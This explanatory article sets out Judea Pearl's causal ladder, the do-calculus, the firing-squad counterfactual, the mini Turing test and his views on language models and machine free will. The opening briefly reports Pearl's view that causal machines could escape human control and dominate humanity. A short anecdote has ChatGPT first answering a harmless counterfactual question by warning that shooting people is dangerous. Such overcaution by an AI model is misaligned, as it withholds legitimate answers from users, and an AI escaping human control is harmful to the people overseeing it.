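# Judea Pearl's view that machines with causal reasoning are achievable and could escape human control

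## Judea Pearl and the ladder of causation

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), believes nothing known prevents machines from reaching human-level intelligence once they can reason about causes and about what would have happened if things had gone differently. He expects such machines to have free will and moral responsibility in a functional sense. He says they could become a new species that dominates ours, but he refuses to put a probability on catastrophe. He thinks language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it, are not the way to human-level intelligence.

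Pearl usually calls the goal strong AI, meaning a machine with the general intellectual abilities of a human being. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) treats strong AI as the same thing as human-level AI, and most people now call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Pearl's argument about it starts from a ranking of questions that he worked out long before today's chatbots.

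### From probability to cause and effect

Pearl, who comes from Tel Aviv, trained as an electrical engineer and in the 1960s worked on new kinds of computer memory, first superconducting films and then plated wires, until semiconductors overtook them. He joined UCLA around 1970 and worked on search, the method chess programs use to look ahead. In the 1980s he turned to reasoning under uncertainty. The expert systems of the time imitated a specialist by chaining together rules that programmers had collected in interviews, but they had no sound way of combining uncertain rules. Probability theory provided one, but most researchers had dismissed it as requiring too much computation. The textbook method needs a table with an entry for every combination of events, so thirty yes-or-no facts require more than a billion entries.

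People manage without any such table, and Pearl asked how. His answer, as he recalled in an interview for The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner*, was that they know what to leave out. The colour of an uncle's eyes, for example, has no bearing on a diagnosis. A Bayesian network represents this knowledge as a graph, with a dot for each variable and arrows between the variables that bear directly on one another. The missing arrows show which facts to leave out of a calculation, which makes many calculations practical.

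At that stage Pearl believed that probability was enough to capture human reasoning. "I was wrong," he told The Peterman Pod. The way experts drew their networks changed his mind. Their arrows always ran from perceived cause to perceived effect, such as from disease to fever, and their judgment got worse when someone asked them for numbers in the opposite direction. Networks with causal arrows were also easier to update. If a manufacturer moves the charger to another corner of the engine, a car-diagnosis network with causal arrows needs only one local repair.

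Neither probability nor school algebra had a symbol for this difference. An equation linking air pressure to a barometer reading can be used to calculate either from the other, but moving the barometer's needle doesn't change the weather. Pearl spent the following decades developing a notation that shows the direction of causation. The Association for Computing Machinery gave him the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on probabilistic and causal reasoning. In 2018 he and Dana Mackenzie, a mathematics writer, published *The Book of Why*, which presented the results to general readers.

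### Seeing, doing, imagining

The ladder of causation sorts questions by the kind of information needed to answer them. The bottom rung is association, or seeing, where someone observes something and adjusts a belief. For example, a doctor revises the estimate of a disease after seeing a symptom, or a forecaster revises an election forecast after seeing a survey. The middle rung is intervention, or doing, which covers questions such as whether taking an aspirin will make a headache go away. The top rung is counterfactuals, or imagining, which covers questions such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

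Pearl and Mackenzie (2018), in *AI Can't Reason Why*, illustrate the gap between the lower two rungs with an imagined drugstore that hands its pricing to a machine-learning program. In the store's records, changes in the price of toothpaste never went with changes in sales, so the program recommends raising the price. Sales then collapse. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors changed theirs, so customers had nowhere cheaper to go and kept buying from the store. The records accurately described what happens when the price rises along with everyone else's, but the store needed to know what happens when it alone raises the price.

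The step from doing to imagining is subtler. Pearl asks listeners to picture an eighty-year-old man who smokes five packs a day and is still alert. The question is how he would be doing if he had never smoked. An experiment could compare smokers with non-smokers on average, but this man's survival is evidence about his constitution. A good answer has to use that evidence while supposing that he never smoked.

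### What a causal model is

Pearl uses a formal causal model for all three kinds of question. The model has four parts. The first is a set of background variables, usually written U, whose values come from outside the model. The second is the set of variables that the model explains, written V. The third is a set of equations, one for each variable in V, that determine its value from the background variables and other variables in V. The fourth is a probability distribution over the background variables, which is the only source of chance in the model.

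Like assignments in a computer program, the equations run in one direction only. Y ← X means that X determines Y, but it doesn't imply anything about what happens to X when someone changes Y.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the probability that Y = 1 among the cases where X happened to equal 1, while P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the probability that Y = 1 across all cases after someone has forced X to 1. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with two dice, where X is their sum and Y is the difference between them. If we observe a sum of 2, the difference must be 0, because both dice show a one. If the person reading the dice instead announces a sum of 2 regardless of what the dice show,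 the probability of a zero difference stays at one in six.

### Why one level cannot settle the next

Two causal models can describe the same pair of yes-or-no variables, X and Y. In Model A, a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X nine times out of ten and takes the opposite value otherwise. In Model B, X always copies a hidden coin, Y copies the same coin nine times out of ten, and X has no influence on Y.

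Models A and B produce the same observations. X and Y are both 1 in 45% of records, both 0 in another 45%, and different in the remaining 10%, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.9 under each model. The models differ if someone forces X to 1. In Model A, Y still usually matches X, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.9. In Model B, forcing X doesn't affect the hidden coin, so the probability is 0.5. More records of the same kind would not distinguish the models, but an experiment that sets X at random would do so quickly.

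Estimating a treatment's effect from observational records can get the direction wrong as well as the size. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of an invented disease to which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance. Nearly all the resistant patients also have high blood pressure, the others never do, and doctors give a certain drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and kills everyone else. In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients, so the drug appears to be beneficial. But if everyone were given the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one were. The records are misleading because doctors gave the drug mainly to patients who would mostly have survived without it.

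Even a randomized experiment can fail to distinguish between two causal models that disagree about how a treatment affects individual patients. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a patient receives the treatment (X = 1) or not (X = 0), and Y = 1 if the patient survives. Let U be a trait of the patient that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one model, Y = U, so the treatment has no effect. In the other, Y = X xor U, which means that the patient survives when exactly one of X and U equals 1. The treatment then saves patients with U = 0 and kills those with U = 1. Because the two groups are equally common, these effects cancel, and under both models a trial finds 50% survival with or without the treatment, however many patients enrol.

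The two models differ on whether a patient who died after the treatment would have lived without it. In the first, the death means that U was 0, and the patient would have died anyway. In the second, it means that U was 1, and the patient would have lived. Changing X never changes any patient's Y in the first model and always changes it in the second. Whether the treatment caused the death therefore depends on which model is true, and no trial that varies X and records Y can show that.

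| | First pair: X drives Y | First pair: hidden common cause | Second pair: Y = U | Second pair: Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Y = 1 after seeing X = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that Y = 1 after forcing X = 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a different X would have changed Y | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(The 0.8 in the last row depends on one further detail, of just the kind that experiments miss. It assumes that in 80% of cases Y follows X and that in the remaining 20% Y ignores X and lands on either value by chance. If instead an independent slip reverses Y in 10% of cases, whatever X is, then changing X would always have changed Y, and every experiment would come out the same.)

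### The firing squad

How does anyone compute a counterfactual, then, if neither records nor trials contain it? Pearl, in *Reasoning with Cause and Effect*, a conference paper of 1999, does it with a story that he has used ever since, and that he later put to ChatGPT. A court may order an execution (U). If it does, the captain gives a signal (C). Two riflemen, A and B, shoot if and only if the captain signals, and the prisoner dies (D) if either of them shoots. Both are accurate, and the prisoner will not die of fright. As equations:

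C = U, A = C, B = C, D = A or B.

Pearl has a three-step procedure for answering counterfactual questions, such as whether a prisoner killed by a firing squad would still be dead if rifleman A had not fired. He calls the steps abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the background from what happened. The prisoner died, so somebody shot, so the captain signalled, so the court gave the order: U is true.
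2. Change the action. Strike out A = C, put "A does not shoot" in its place and touch nothing else.
3. Recompute. U is true, so the captain signals and B shoots, and the prisoner dies.

The prisoner would still be dead. Only U carries over from the real world to the imagined one, and everything downstream of it must be recalculated. The surgery in the second step is needed because ordinary logic would give the wrong answer. In the original story, A's failure to fire proves that the captain never signalled, and so that the prisoner is alive. Once A's equation is removed, A's failure to fire is no longer evidence of anything.

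Under David Lewis's older philosophical theory, a counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where its "if" clause is true. Pearl objects that similarity gives the wrong answer unless it already takes causal laws into account. For example, "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started" sounds true, but a world where the button had a loose wire looks far more like ours than one in ruins. Equations avoid this problem because they specify which mechanism to change and which to keep.

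Pearl then adds probabilities to the story. The court orders the execution with probability p, and rifleman A pulls the trigger out of nerves with probability q, whatever the court decides. Pearl doesn't give p and q values, but this example uses p = 0.7 and q = 0.1. The two uncertain events give four possible backgrounds.

| Court order? | A nervous? | Chance beforehand | What happens | Chance once the prisoner is dead | If A had held fire |
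|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.07 | Dies | 0.096 | Dies |
| Yes | No | 0.63 | Dies | 0.863 | Dies |
| No | Yes | 0.03 | Dies | 0.041 | Lives |
| No | No | 0.27 | Lives | 0 | n/a |

The death rules out the last row. The other three add up to 0.73, and dividing each by 0.73 gives the revised chances; that is the abduction step. Holding A's fire saves the prisoner only in the third row, where there was no order and nerves alone killed him. The chance that he would have lived is therefore

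q(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)) = 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%.

The same model gives quite different probabilities for questions that sound almost alike. If an observer sees that A did not fire, the prisoner is certainly alive, because A would have fired if there had been an order. If someone takes A's rifle away beforehand, the prisoner has a 30% chance of living, which is the chance that the court never gave the order. If the prisoner is dead, there is a 4% chance that he would have lived if A had not fired. These three cases correspond, in order, to the three rungs of the ladder. According to *Counterfactual Reasoning*, a textbook treatment of the example, one reason for using a firing squad is that each shooter can tell himself the prisoner would have died without him. In this model, there is a 96% chance that rifleman A is right about that.

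Some statisticians distrust such calculations. Philip Dawid objected in the 1990s that nobody can ever observe both what happened and what would have happened, so a joint probability for the two may have no meaning. Pearl replies that a causal model gives it one, because both outcomes depend on the same background, and the background has a probability. That answers the objection about meaning, but the 4% still depends on the model's equations, and the xor example shows that experiments may never determine which model is correct.

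### What the hierarchy theorem proves

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that these small examples are typical rather than contrived. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers all causal models over a finite set of variables, and it shows that the models for which a lower level fixes a higher one form a set of measure zero. If a model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, then with probability 1 some other model agrees with it on every lower-level fact and disagrees higher up. In practice, answering questions at one level requires knowledge from that level or above.

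Observational data alone are never enough to determine the effects of every intervention. If the variables depend on one another, one can always write a rival model in which a single hidden cause produces them all and none affects any other, as in Model B but on a larger scale. If they look independent, one can add an influence that operates only in cases that never arise without an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues give a model in which a treatment would save a quarter of patients, but none of those patients normally receives it. The records show half of both treated and untreated patients surviving, yet treating everyone would raise survival to 75%. Experiments, however, can determine the counterfactuals in some cases. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives the simplest, a finite model with no randomness. Engineers build near-deterministic devices on purpose,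 and nobody draws the world's mechanisms at random from a mathematical space, so "almost never" does not measure how often such exceptions occur in practice.

Bareinboim and colleagues point out that if a system can represent only the questions of one level, no amount of time, memory or data will enable it to answer those of the next. Pearl applies the point to deep learning, the method behind most current AI. He argues that a system stays at the lowest level as long as it optimises some property of the data without reference to the world outside the data, however sophisticated that property is.

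It is easy to read more into the theorem than it contains. Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote that it is no general impossibility result for causal inference, and much of their field consists of ways to climb with the help of assumptions. The drug example shows how. Suppose that a patient's resistance influences the doctors only through blood pressure. Then a formula that Pearl uses recovers the effect of the drug from the hospital's records alone:

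P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), summing over the values z of Z.

Here Z is high blood pressure. Among patients with high blood pressure, everyone who took the drug survived. Among patients without it, 1.6% of those who took the drug survived. The two groups make up 23.75% and 76.25% of the population, so the weighted average survival rate is 25%, the same as an experiment on everyone would give. This result was calculated without running that experiment, using the records and an assumption about how doctors choose their patients.

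The data may not be able to test this assumption. In Pearl's own illustration of the formula, in which Z influences both treatment and outcome, the assumptions have no testable consequences, and the answer depends on them entirely. Researchers well outside Pearl's circle also accept that causal conclusions need assumptions that purely associational ones do not. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a comparison of three frameworks by statisticians, starts from this premise.

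Pearl concluded in 2018 that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines". The word "solely" matters because the theorem limits what a machine can infer from lower-level information, but not what information it can obtain. A programmer can give it a causal diagram. A robot that pushes objects about collects second-level data, much as a child does, Pearl notes, through playful manipulation of its surroundings. Some search methods also recover parts of a causal diagram from observations, under fairly mild assumptions. These routes are all consistent with the theorem because each adds something from a higher rung, and a machine could take any of them.

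## Why Pearl thinks strong AI is achievable, but not by enlarging language models

Pearl was confident about strong AI long before he worked on causation. He told The Peterman Pod that in the 1960s, when computers filled whole rooms and ran on punched cards, everybody in the field already believed that machines would one day do whatever people can do, though they didn't know how or when. They would probably have guessed twenty years, which was far too optimistic, but Pearl still believes it will happen. He says he sees no human capability that silicon could not emulate. He grants that people may think as they do partly because their brains are made of organic material, and considers this a legitimate scientific question, but leaves it to others.

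Pearl's more specific reason is that counterfactual reasoning, which once looked peculiarly human, can be done by calculation. In his 2018 paper on theoretical impediments, he concedes that basing human-level AI on causal reasoning would have been speculative twenty years earlier, because there was no mathematics of counterfactuals. That mathematics now exists, and a program can follow the three steps that answer the firing-squad question.

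Pearl singles out this ability because he thinks it helped our ancestors advance quickly. Eagles evolved superb eyesight over millions of years, while people went from the naked eye to eyeglasses and telescopes in about a thousand years. He attributes the difference to a mental blueprint of the environment that people can alter in imagination, which lets them try out a hunt or a tool before spending effort on it. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie admit that they cannot prove this account of prehistory.

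### The recipe

When The Peterman Pod's host asked in 2026 what could lead to AGI, Pearl proposed combining statistical learning with a calculus of interventions and a calculus of counterfactuals. Statistical learning infers the properties of a population from a limited sample. Pearl calls this a very hard problem and would happily use language models for it. He said "I don't see any impediment" to this combination reaching AGI, with all its dangers.

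The hospital example from the previous section illustrates how the parts would fit together. There, the causal assumptions led to a formula based on survival rates among patients with and without high blood pressure. With one yes-or-no measurement, counting the records is enough to find those rates. With hundreds of measurements per patient, hardly any two patients match, so a neural network has to estimate the probabilities. The causal model still determines which probabilities to estimate. In causaLens' *Judea Pearl on the Future of AI*, an interview by the founder of a company that sells causal software, Pearl says researchers know exactly how to use deep learning in this role but not yet how to use it at a higher level.

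Pearl expects machines with causal reasoning to do science. In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he said the field's next step would be a robot scientist that plans its own experiments. Humans would first program models of reality into machines, perhaps within ten years. Later, machines would propose their own models and refine them using evidence, much as astronomers replaced circular orbits around the earth with elliptical orbits around the sun.

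In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), Pearl describes the machine more fully. It chooses its next experiment and can modify its theory by changing one part and keeping the rest, as Einstein refined Newtonian physics without throwing it out. Pearl calls this a local perturbation. Causal models suit the method because a machine can replace one equation and leave the others alone. Pearl said that no machine could do this in 2023, but that he could envision how it might work. He thinks general AI will eventually become smarter than scientists this way.

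Pearl says causal reasoning is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. He told Mackenzie that a machine also needs vision and language. In Axios' *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines*, he added social intelligence, humour and perhaps fear of death. He told The Peterman Pod that built-in curiosity is necessary too, though he wasn't sure it would be enough. He told causaLens that causal reasoning is the only component with a science behind it so far. His claim of "no impediment" therefore has good support for causal reasoning but much less for the other components, where it is an expectation.

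### The mini Turing test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a computer counts as thinking if people who question it in writing cannot tell it from a human. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Mechanization of Causal Inference*, Pearl (2012) described a smaller version, the mini Turing test, in which someone gives a machine a simple story and then asks causal questions about it. The test leaves out vision, language and other parts of intelligence. Pearl and Mackenzie explain that it is also easier because the machine may receive the story in any convenient form and doesn't have to learn it from experience.

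One of Pearl's stories has five yes-or-no facts: whether the season is dry, whether the sprinkler is on, whether it rained, whether the pavement is wet and whether it is slippery. If the season is dry and the pavement is slippery, it probably didn't rain, since the sprinkler is a likelier explanation. If the sprinkler turns out to be off, rain becomes more likely. But turning the sprinkler on wouldn't make rain less likely, since it would only wet the pavement. If the sprinkler is running and the pavement is wet, the pavement would probably have been dry without the sprinkler, because a running sprinkler suggests a dry season, when rain is unlikely.

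An obvious way to cheat is to store every question with its answer. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point against Turing in 1980 with his Chinese room, where someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Pearl replies that such a book would be too long for anyone to make.

With ten yes-or-no variables, an experimenter can leave each one alone, force it to 0 or force it to 1, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 regimes, not counting counterfactuals. For each regime, the book must list the probability of every combination of values among the variables left alone. Each variable is in one of four conditions (left alone and 0, left alone and 1, forced to 0, forced to 1), so the book needs 4^10 = 1,048,576 entries. In his lecture, Pearl gives this figure in round numbers, as 1,000 × 1,000, and multiplies it by another 1,000 for counterfactuals.

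| Yes-or-no variables | Regimes (3^n) | Probabilities over all regimes (4^n) | With Pearl's allowance for counterfactuals (8^n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 59,049 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | about 1.1 trillion | about 10^18 |
| 30 | about 2 × 10^14 | about 10^18 | about 10^27 |

A billion entries would fit on a laptop, so cheating is still possible with ten variables. But at 89 variables the number in the last column passes 10^80, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a child can talk about far more than 89 things.

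A causal model avoids the explosion. The sprinkler story needs only eleven numbers: the chance of a dry season, the chances of sprinkler and rain in each season, the chance of a wet pavement under each of the four combinations of sprinkler and rain, and the chance that the pavement is slippery when wet and when dry. Those numbers and the diagram determine the probabilities in all 243 regimes. Answering counterfactual questions also requires the equations, but it doesn't require a list.

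Pearl concludes that a machine can answer so many questions only by exploiting the constraints of its subject, and that this is what understanding means. He therefore claims that a machine that can fake causal understanding has it. There are too many questions for a machine to rely on a list of stored answers, but this doesn't quite meet Searle's objection that following rules, however short, is not understanding. Pearl's reply rests on his definition of understanding, which someone who thinks understanding requires more than correct answers has no reason to accept.

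Pearl's argument also does not rule out understanding in neural networks. He told causaLens that a trained network might one day approximate the Chinese room's list, although "we are not there yet". If a network did so with modest memory, for stories nobody had written about, it could not be relying on a list, and by Pearl's own standard it would understand the stories. So a language model that passes the mini test has either found the constraints or copied the answers.

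### Borrowed answers

Pearl thinks that language models copy, or "steal", from the internet, as he put it to The Peterman Pod, and so avoid the computation they would need to fake intelligence without copying. He came to this explanation after ChatGPT contradicted his earlier, simpler conclusion.

Pearl's earlier view was that deep learning is curve fitting, a more elaborate version of drawing a line through a set of points. He told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that he was still very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. In a paper that year, he wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer questions about new interventions, such as what would happen if a government banned cigarettes. He compared such machines to Babylonian astronomers, who made more accurate astronomical predictions than their Greek rivals. The Greeks imagined tubes of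 fire and an earth riding on turtles' backs, but Pearl credits their habit of building models with prompting Eratosthenes to measure the earth's radius.

*The Book of Why* argues that deep-learning systems will never answer questions about interventions as long as they use only observational data and have no causal model. For example, every record of a firing squad shows either an order, a signal, two shots and a death, or none of these. The records therefore can't show what happens when one rifleman holds his fire, though an article about firing squads may state it.

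Pearl told Mackenzie in 2023 that he had overlooked this possibility. The ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore", he said, because the data is text, which may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. The theorem still holds, because it doesn't rule out using higher-level information to answer higher-level questions. But his concession removes the mathematical argument that a system trained on text must fail at causal questions.

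Pearl had tried the firing squad example on ChatGPT himself, asking what would have happened to the dead prisoner if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT first responded that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it answered that the second soldier could still have killed him. Eventually it gave what Pearl called an A+ answer: the prisoner would still be dead, because the second soldier would have fired on the same signal. It also called this a case of "overdetermination", the philosophers' term for an effect with more than one sufficient cause. Pearl told causaLens that he took this for a cookbook answer from philosophy papers. He may well be right, because he had been publishing the example since 1999. A questioner who keeps prompting until the right answer appears also supplies some of the knowledge.

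Pearl also said that ChatGPT had no causal model into which it could fit new knowledge, and that it would need prompting from scratch if given a story about inoculations with the same causal structure. He didn't describe a test of this claim, but experiments can check it.

In *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, the philosopher Justin Tiehen accepts that language models borrow from human writing but draws a different conclusion. He argues that although observational data may not reveal causes, text contains words like "cause" and "would have", so a system confined to association can learn which counterfactual sentences tend to accompany a description of a firing squad. He therefore expects some language model to pass the mini test without grasping interventions or counterfactuals, and he counts this against the test. Such a system originates nothing, because it depends on the writing of people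 who can act and imagine.

That standard would also rule out Pearl's own programs, since a human writes their causal diagrams. The more useful difference is that a causal program can use one borrowed diagram to compute answers to questions nobody has asked before, which a system that only repeats answers cannot do. An examiner can distinguish the two with the mini test by using new stories.

Reinforcement learning falls between observation and intervention, because the machine tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Pearl places it at "level one and three-fourths". After many games of chess, he told Mackenzie, a program may find that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but it can infer nothing about a third move that it hasn't tried. It also cannot work out from separate trials of A and B what happens if it does both. Suppose that flipping either of two switches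 alone turns on a lamp. Flipping both might leave the lamp on, or the second flip might turn it off again, as with the wiring common on staircases. A program that has tried only one switch at a time cannot tell which will happen.

His remark about the third move goes too far if it covers chess programs in general. Arthur Samuel's early checkers program, which Pearl describes admiringly on The Peterman Pod, learned how much weight to give different features of a position. A program can use such weights to score positions it has not encountered before. A program that has the rules can also look ahead. Pearl's remark is true of a learner that has only a record of its own trials, with no rules and no way of recognising similar cases.

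By January 2026, Pearl's position had settled. In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, the podcaster Sam Harris (2026) asked him whether language models were a dead end. Pearl answered that they were a step, but that more data and scale would not overcome their limits. Harris then suggested giving them the hospital's own data as well as the doctors' articles. Pearl replied that, according to his ladder of causation, causation cannot be derived from correlation.

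That reply is sound for a machine that has only the hospital's data, but it doesn't settle Harris's case, in which the machine also has the articles and the many causal assumptions in them. The theorem doesn't establish whether a model trained on text can apply those assumptions to figures that no doctor has interpreted, because that depends on how well the model generalises. Pearl's doubt about scaling may be correct, but since 2023 it has been a prediction about what such systems will learn. Separately, he told Mackenzie that ChatGPT "actually slowed down our progress toward general AI" by drawing resources away from what he considers the right approach.

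### Raw data and experiments

Pearl has proposed a test that a system could not pass by borrowing from what people have written. On The Peterman Pod, he suggested giving the system raw data about patients, cancer and smoking, letting it run some experiments, and seeing whether it can work as an automated scientist. He thinks today's language models cannot do this without access to articles on the internet.

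The test is fair because it includes experiments. Pearl says that human researchers couldn't succeed with observations alone either. The machine must also acquire its own causal model, a difficulty that the mini Turing test deliberately avoided by supplying one.

The test's difficulty depends on what "without access" means. If it means that the system must never have learned from human writing, the test excludes every language model, but it would also exclude any scientist who has been to school. Pearl would point to babies, who become quite intelligent by playing with toys in a crib. But he also told Mackenzie that people are born with a causal template, so babies don't learn from data alone. On a milder reading, the system may have learned from any text, but the examiner chooses a problem that no article covers or disguises the names of the variables. That version would show whether the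 system has learned a method of inquiry or only its results.

Some current tests resemble the milder version. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and discover how they work without instructions in words. With software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%. Puzzle environments are much tidier than cancer wards, but the model is unlikely to have reached scores like these by copying answers.

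### Where the causal model comes from

Pearl's seeing no impediment to strong AI doesn't show that someone can build it, since nobody saw an impediment in 1965 either. Researchers recognised the gap between seeing and doing late, and Pearl could not have listed it as a difficulty while he still believed that probability was enough. Other unrecognised obstacles may lie between today's causal calculus and general intelligence. However, the gap blocked only learning from observation alone and left several other methods open. Pearl's argument is a fair reason to believe that strong AI is possible, but it doesn't indicate how long the work will take.

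The recipe also starts from a causal model without explaining how the machine gets one. Pearl and Mackenzie deliberately worked on representing causal knowledge first and left its acquisition for later, because a robot that pushes things about will forget what it learns unless it has a way to store the results. They expected acquisition to require some mixture of experiment, observation and help from the programmer, and called it a major challenge.

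The host of the Peterman Pod asked Pearl where the causal graph comes from. Pearl said it comes from judgment, if the judgment is meaningful and somebody is willing to defend it. He is certain that a rooster's crowing doesn't affect the sun, though he has never done the experiment and sees no need for one, and a few assumptions of this kind save an enormous amount of computation. Asked what happens if the intuition is wrong, he replied, "Indeed, that's our problem," and added that language models share it because they average the judgments of everyone who writes on the internet.

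When Mackenzie asked how anyone can tell that a causal model is right, Pearl answered that nobody knows for sure, because evidence can refute a model but never prove it. The missing arrows in a diagram are what make it possible to refute. In the sprinkler story, no arrow runs directly from the season to the wet pavement, because the model assumes that the season affects the pavement only through the rain and the sprinkler. Among days with the same rain and the same sprinkler setting, the pavement should therefore be wet equally often in both seasons. If it is wet more often in the dry season, the model is wrong, perhaps because the neighbours wash their cars then. Adding one arrow would repair the diagram, and Pearl wants a machine scientist to make local changes like this. A diagram with every possible arrow can't be tested this way, so its user has to rely on experiments or judgment.

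This describes well how human scientists work, and they aren't required to prove their first assumptions. But it doesn't explain how a machine would get sensible first assumptions about roosters, rain or tumours. A programmer could write them in, but only for a small part of what an adult knows. An inborn template like the one Pearl credits to babies might supply the general form of a causal model, but someone would first have to work out what the template contains. The most plentiful source is human writing, where language models got theirs. Pearl's argument doesn't rule out a machine that takes its first causal model from there too, provided it can then test and correct the model.

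## From counterfactual reasoning to free will and moral responsibility

Pearl's machine scientist revises its model of the world when evidence contradicts it. He thinks a machine that could revise its own decisions in a similar way would have free will and moral responsibility, at least in a functional sense. Cambridge University Press (2009) mentioned his 2009 Forbes article, "Giving Computers Free Will", on its blog. His fullest account is in "Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions", the last chapter of *The Book of Why*.

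In that chapter, Pearl says a strong AI should understand the sentence "I should have acted differently". He translates it into a counterfactual: I did x and the result was y, but if I had done x′, the result would have been better. A program can evaluate this with the same three steps it uses for the firing squad example, except that the action is now the machine's own.

### A car that reviews its accident

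Pearl and Mackenzie imagine a self-driving car that honks at a drunken pedestrian and then has an accident. Its software works out what would have happened without the honk, using a causal model in which liquor impairs judgment and impaired judgment leads to erratic movement. If the pedestrian lurched into the road when he heard the horn, that is evidence that he was drunk. The software keeps this conclusion and recalculates without the honk. If he would probably have stayed on the kerb, honking was a mistake. The lesson applies to drunk pedestrians rather than to all pedestrians, because a sober one would have stepped back.

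This is regret in a functional sense, which doesn't require the car to feel bad about the accident. The software compares what happened with the better outcome that a different action would have produced, and the comparison changes what the car does next time.

In another of Pearl's examples, his house robot vacuums upstairs while he is asleep, and he tells it, "You shouldn't have woken me up." A robot that only connects the complaint with vacuuming upstairs might never vacuum there again. Pearl wants it to understand that vacuum cleaners make noise, that noise wakes people and that people dislike being woken. It would then also avoid vacuuming downstairs while he sleeps, but would still vacuum when he is out or when the vacuum cleaner has a silencer.

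### Using an intention as evidence

Regret comes too late to help the pedestrian, so Pearl also wants a machine to catch a mistake before making it, by treating its own intention as evidence. He writes the quantity it needs as P(Y<sub>X=x′</sub> = y′ | X = x), the probability that the result would be y′ if the machine did x′, given that it is about to do x. He would like a machine to be able to resist temptation, and his example is a former smoker who feels tempted to light a cigarette and asks what the temptation indicates about his situation.

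A football example shows why an intention can be informative. Suppose a robot must pass to Joe or Charlie, and defenders crowd each of them equally often. A pass to the crowded player succeeds 20% of the time, and a pass to the free player 60%. The robot's fast software reacts to movement, so it always picks the crowded player. The slower software that could overrule it doesn't receive the defenders' positions in time.

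If the programmers make the robot pass at random, its passes to Joe and Charlie each succeed 40% of the time, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either. But when the robot is about to pass to Joe, it can infer that Joe is the crowded one. Passing to Charlie instead raises its chance of success from 20% to 60%. The robot only needs a record of what it intended to do, what it did and how that turned out, even if it doesn't know what is wrong with its reactions.

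Pearl suspects that children build up a record like this. They may have something like an intention generator that signals what they are supposed to do, and they love to defy it and watch what happens. He thinks they begin to take moral responsibility for their actions when they start adjusting their own software in response.

He concludes that agency requires at least three components:

- a causal model of the world;
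- a causal model of the machine's own software, however superficial;
- a memory of how its intentions corresponded to events.

The robot's model of its own software has to be a rough blueprint because no machine can process a complete copy of itself, so its explanations would have gaps. If asked why it passed to Charlie, it might reply that the alternative was less attractive, but for other actions it might have no useful answer. Pearl says people are no better at explaining their actions, since a footballer who explains a pass afterwards is often reconstructing reasons that never consciously prompted it.

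### Robots that blame each other

When a coach tells a player "You should have passed the ball to Charlie", the coach wants the player to choose differently in similar situations. Nobody could list all those situations, and the coach doesn't know which processes in the player's brain led to the choice. The player has better access to those processes, so the coach names the better action and leaves the player to find and correct whatever led to the original one. Pearl says in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Judea Pearl* that the alternative would be to tell the player to go and change his software.

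Pearl therefore conjectures that a team of robots would play football better if they talked to each other as if each had chosen its actions. He told Quanta Magazine that "you should have" means you could have controlled the urges that made you act as you did. He expects robots to show signs of free will first by talking this way and then by playing better football.

The conjecture is uncertain because robots, unlike people, could send each other exact numerical corrections or even replacement code. Pearl admits that the benefit for communication between robots remains to be seen. He is more confident about communication with people, because they constantly talk about options and intentions, and a machine that works with them has to understand that vocabulary.

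### An illusion worth programming

Pearl calls free will an illusion because he thinks our actions result from electrical signals in the brain, which are close enough to deterministic that quantum physics makes no practical difference. Yet he can't reconcile this with his vivid sensation that he can choose whether to touch his nose. He considers himself a compatibilist, someone who believes free will and determinism can both be true. He compares the apparent conflict to one in physics, where the equations for individual particles work equally well backwards in time but smoke never flows back into a chimney, and both descriptions are correct at their own level.

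Pearl is interested in why evolution gave people the sensation of free will. If that sensation helps people discuss their intentions and correct their mistakes, programmers have a reason to give machines the same ability. He expects the philosophical puzzle about free will to disappear once a deterministic machine has those benefits.

The robot footballer does represent two passes, compare them and sometimes overrule its first reaction. The only illusion is the impression that nothing determined the result. Pearl wants programmers to reproduce this deliberation, and he thinks machines may also benefit from "believing" in their own free will, to the extent that they can observe an intention and act differently.

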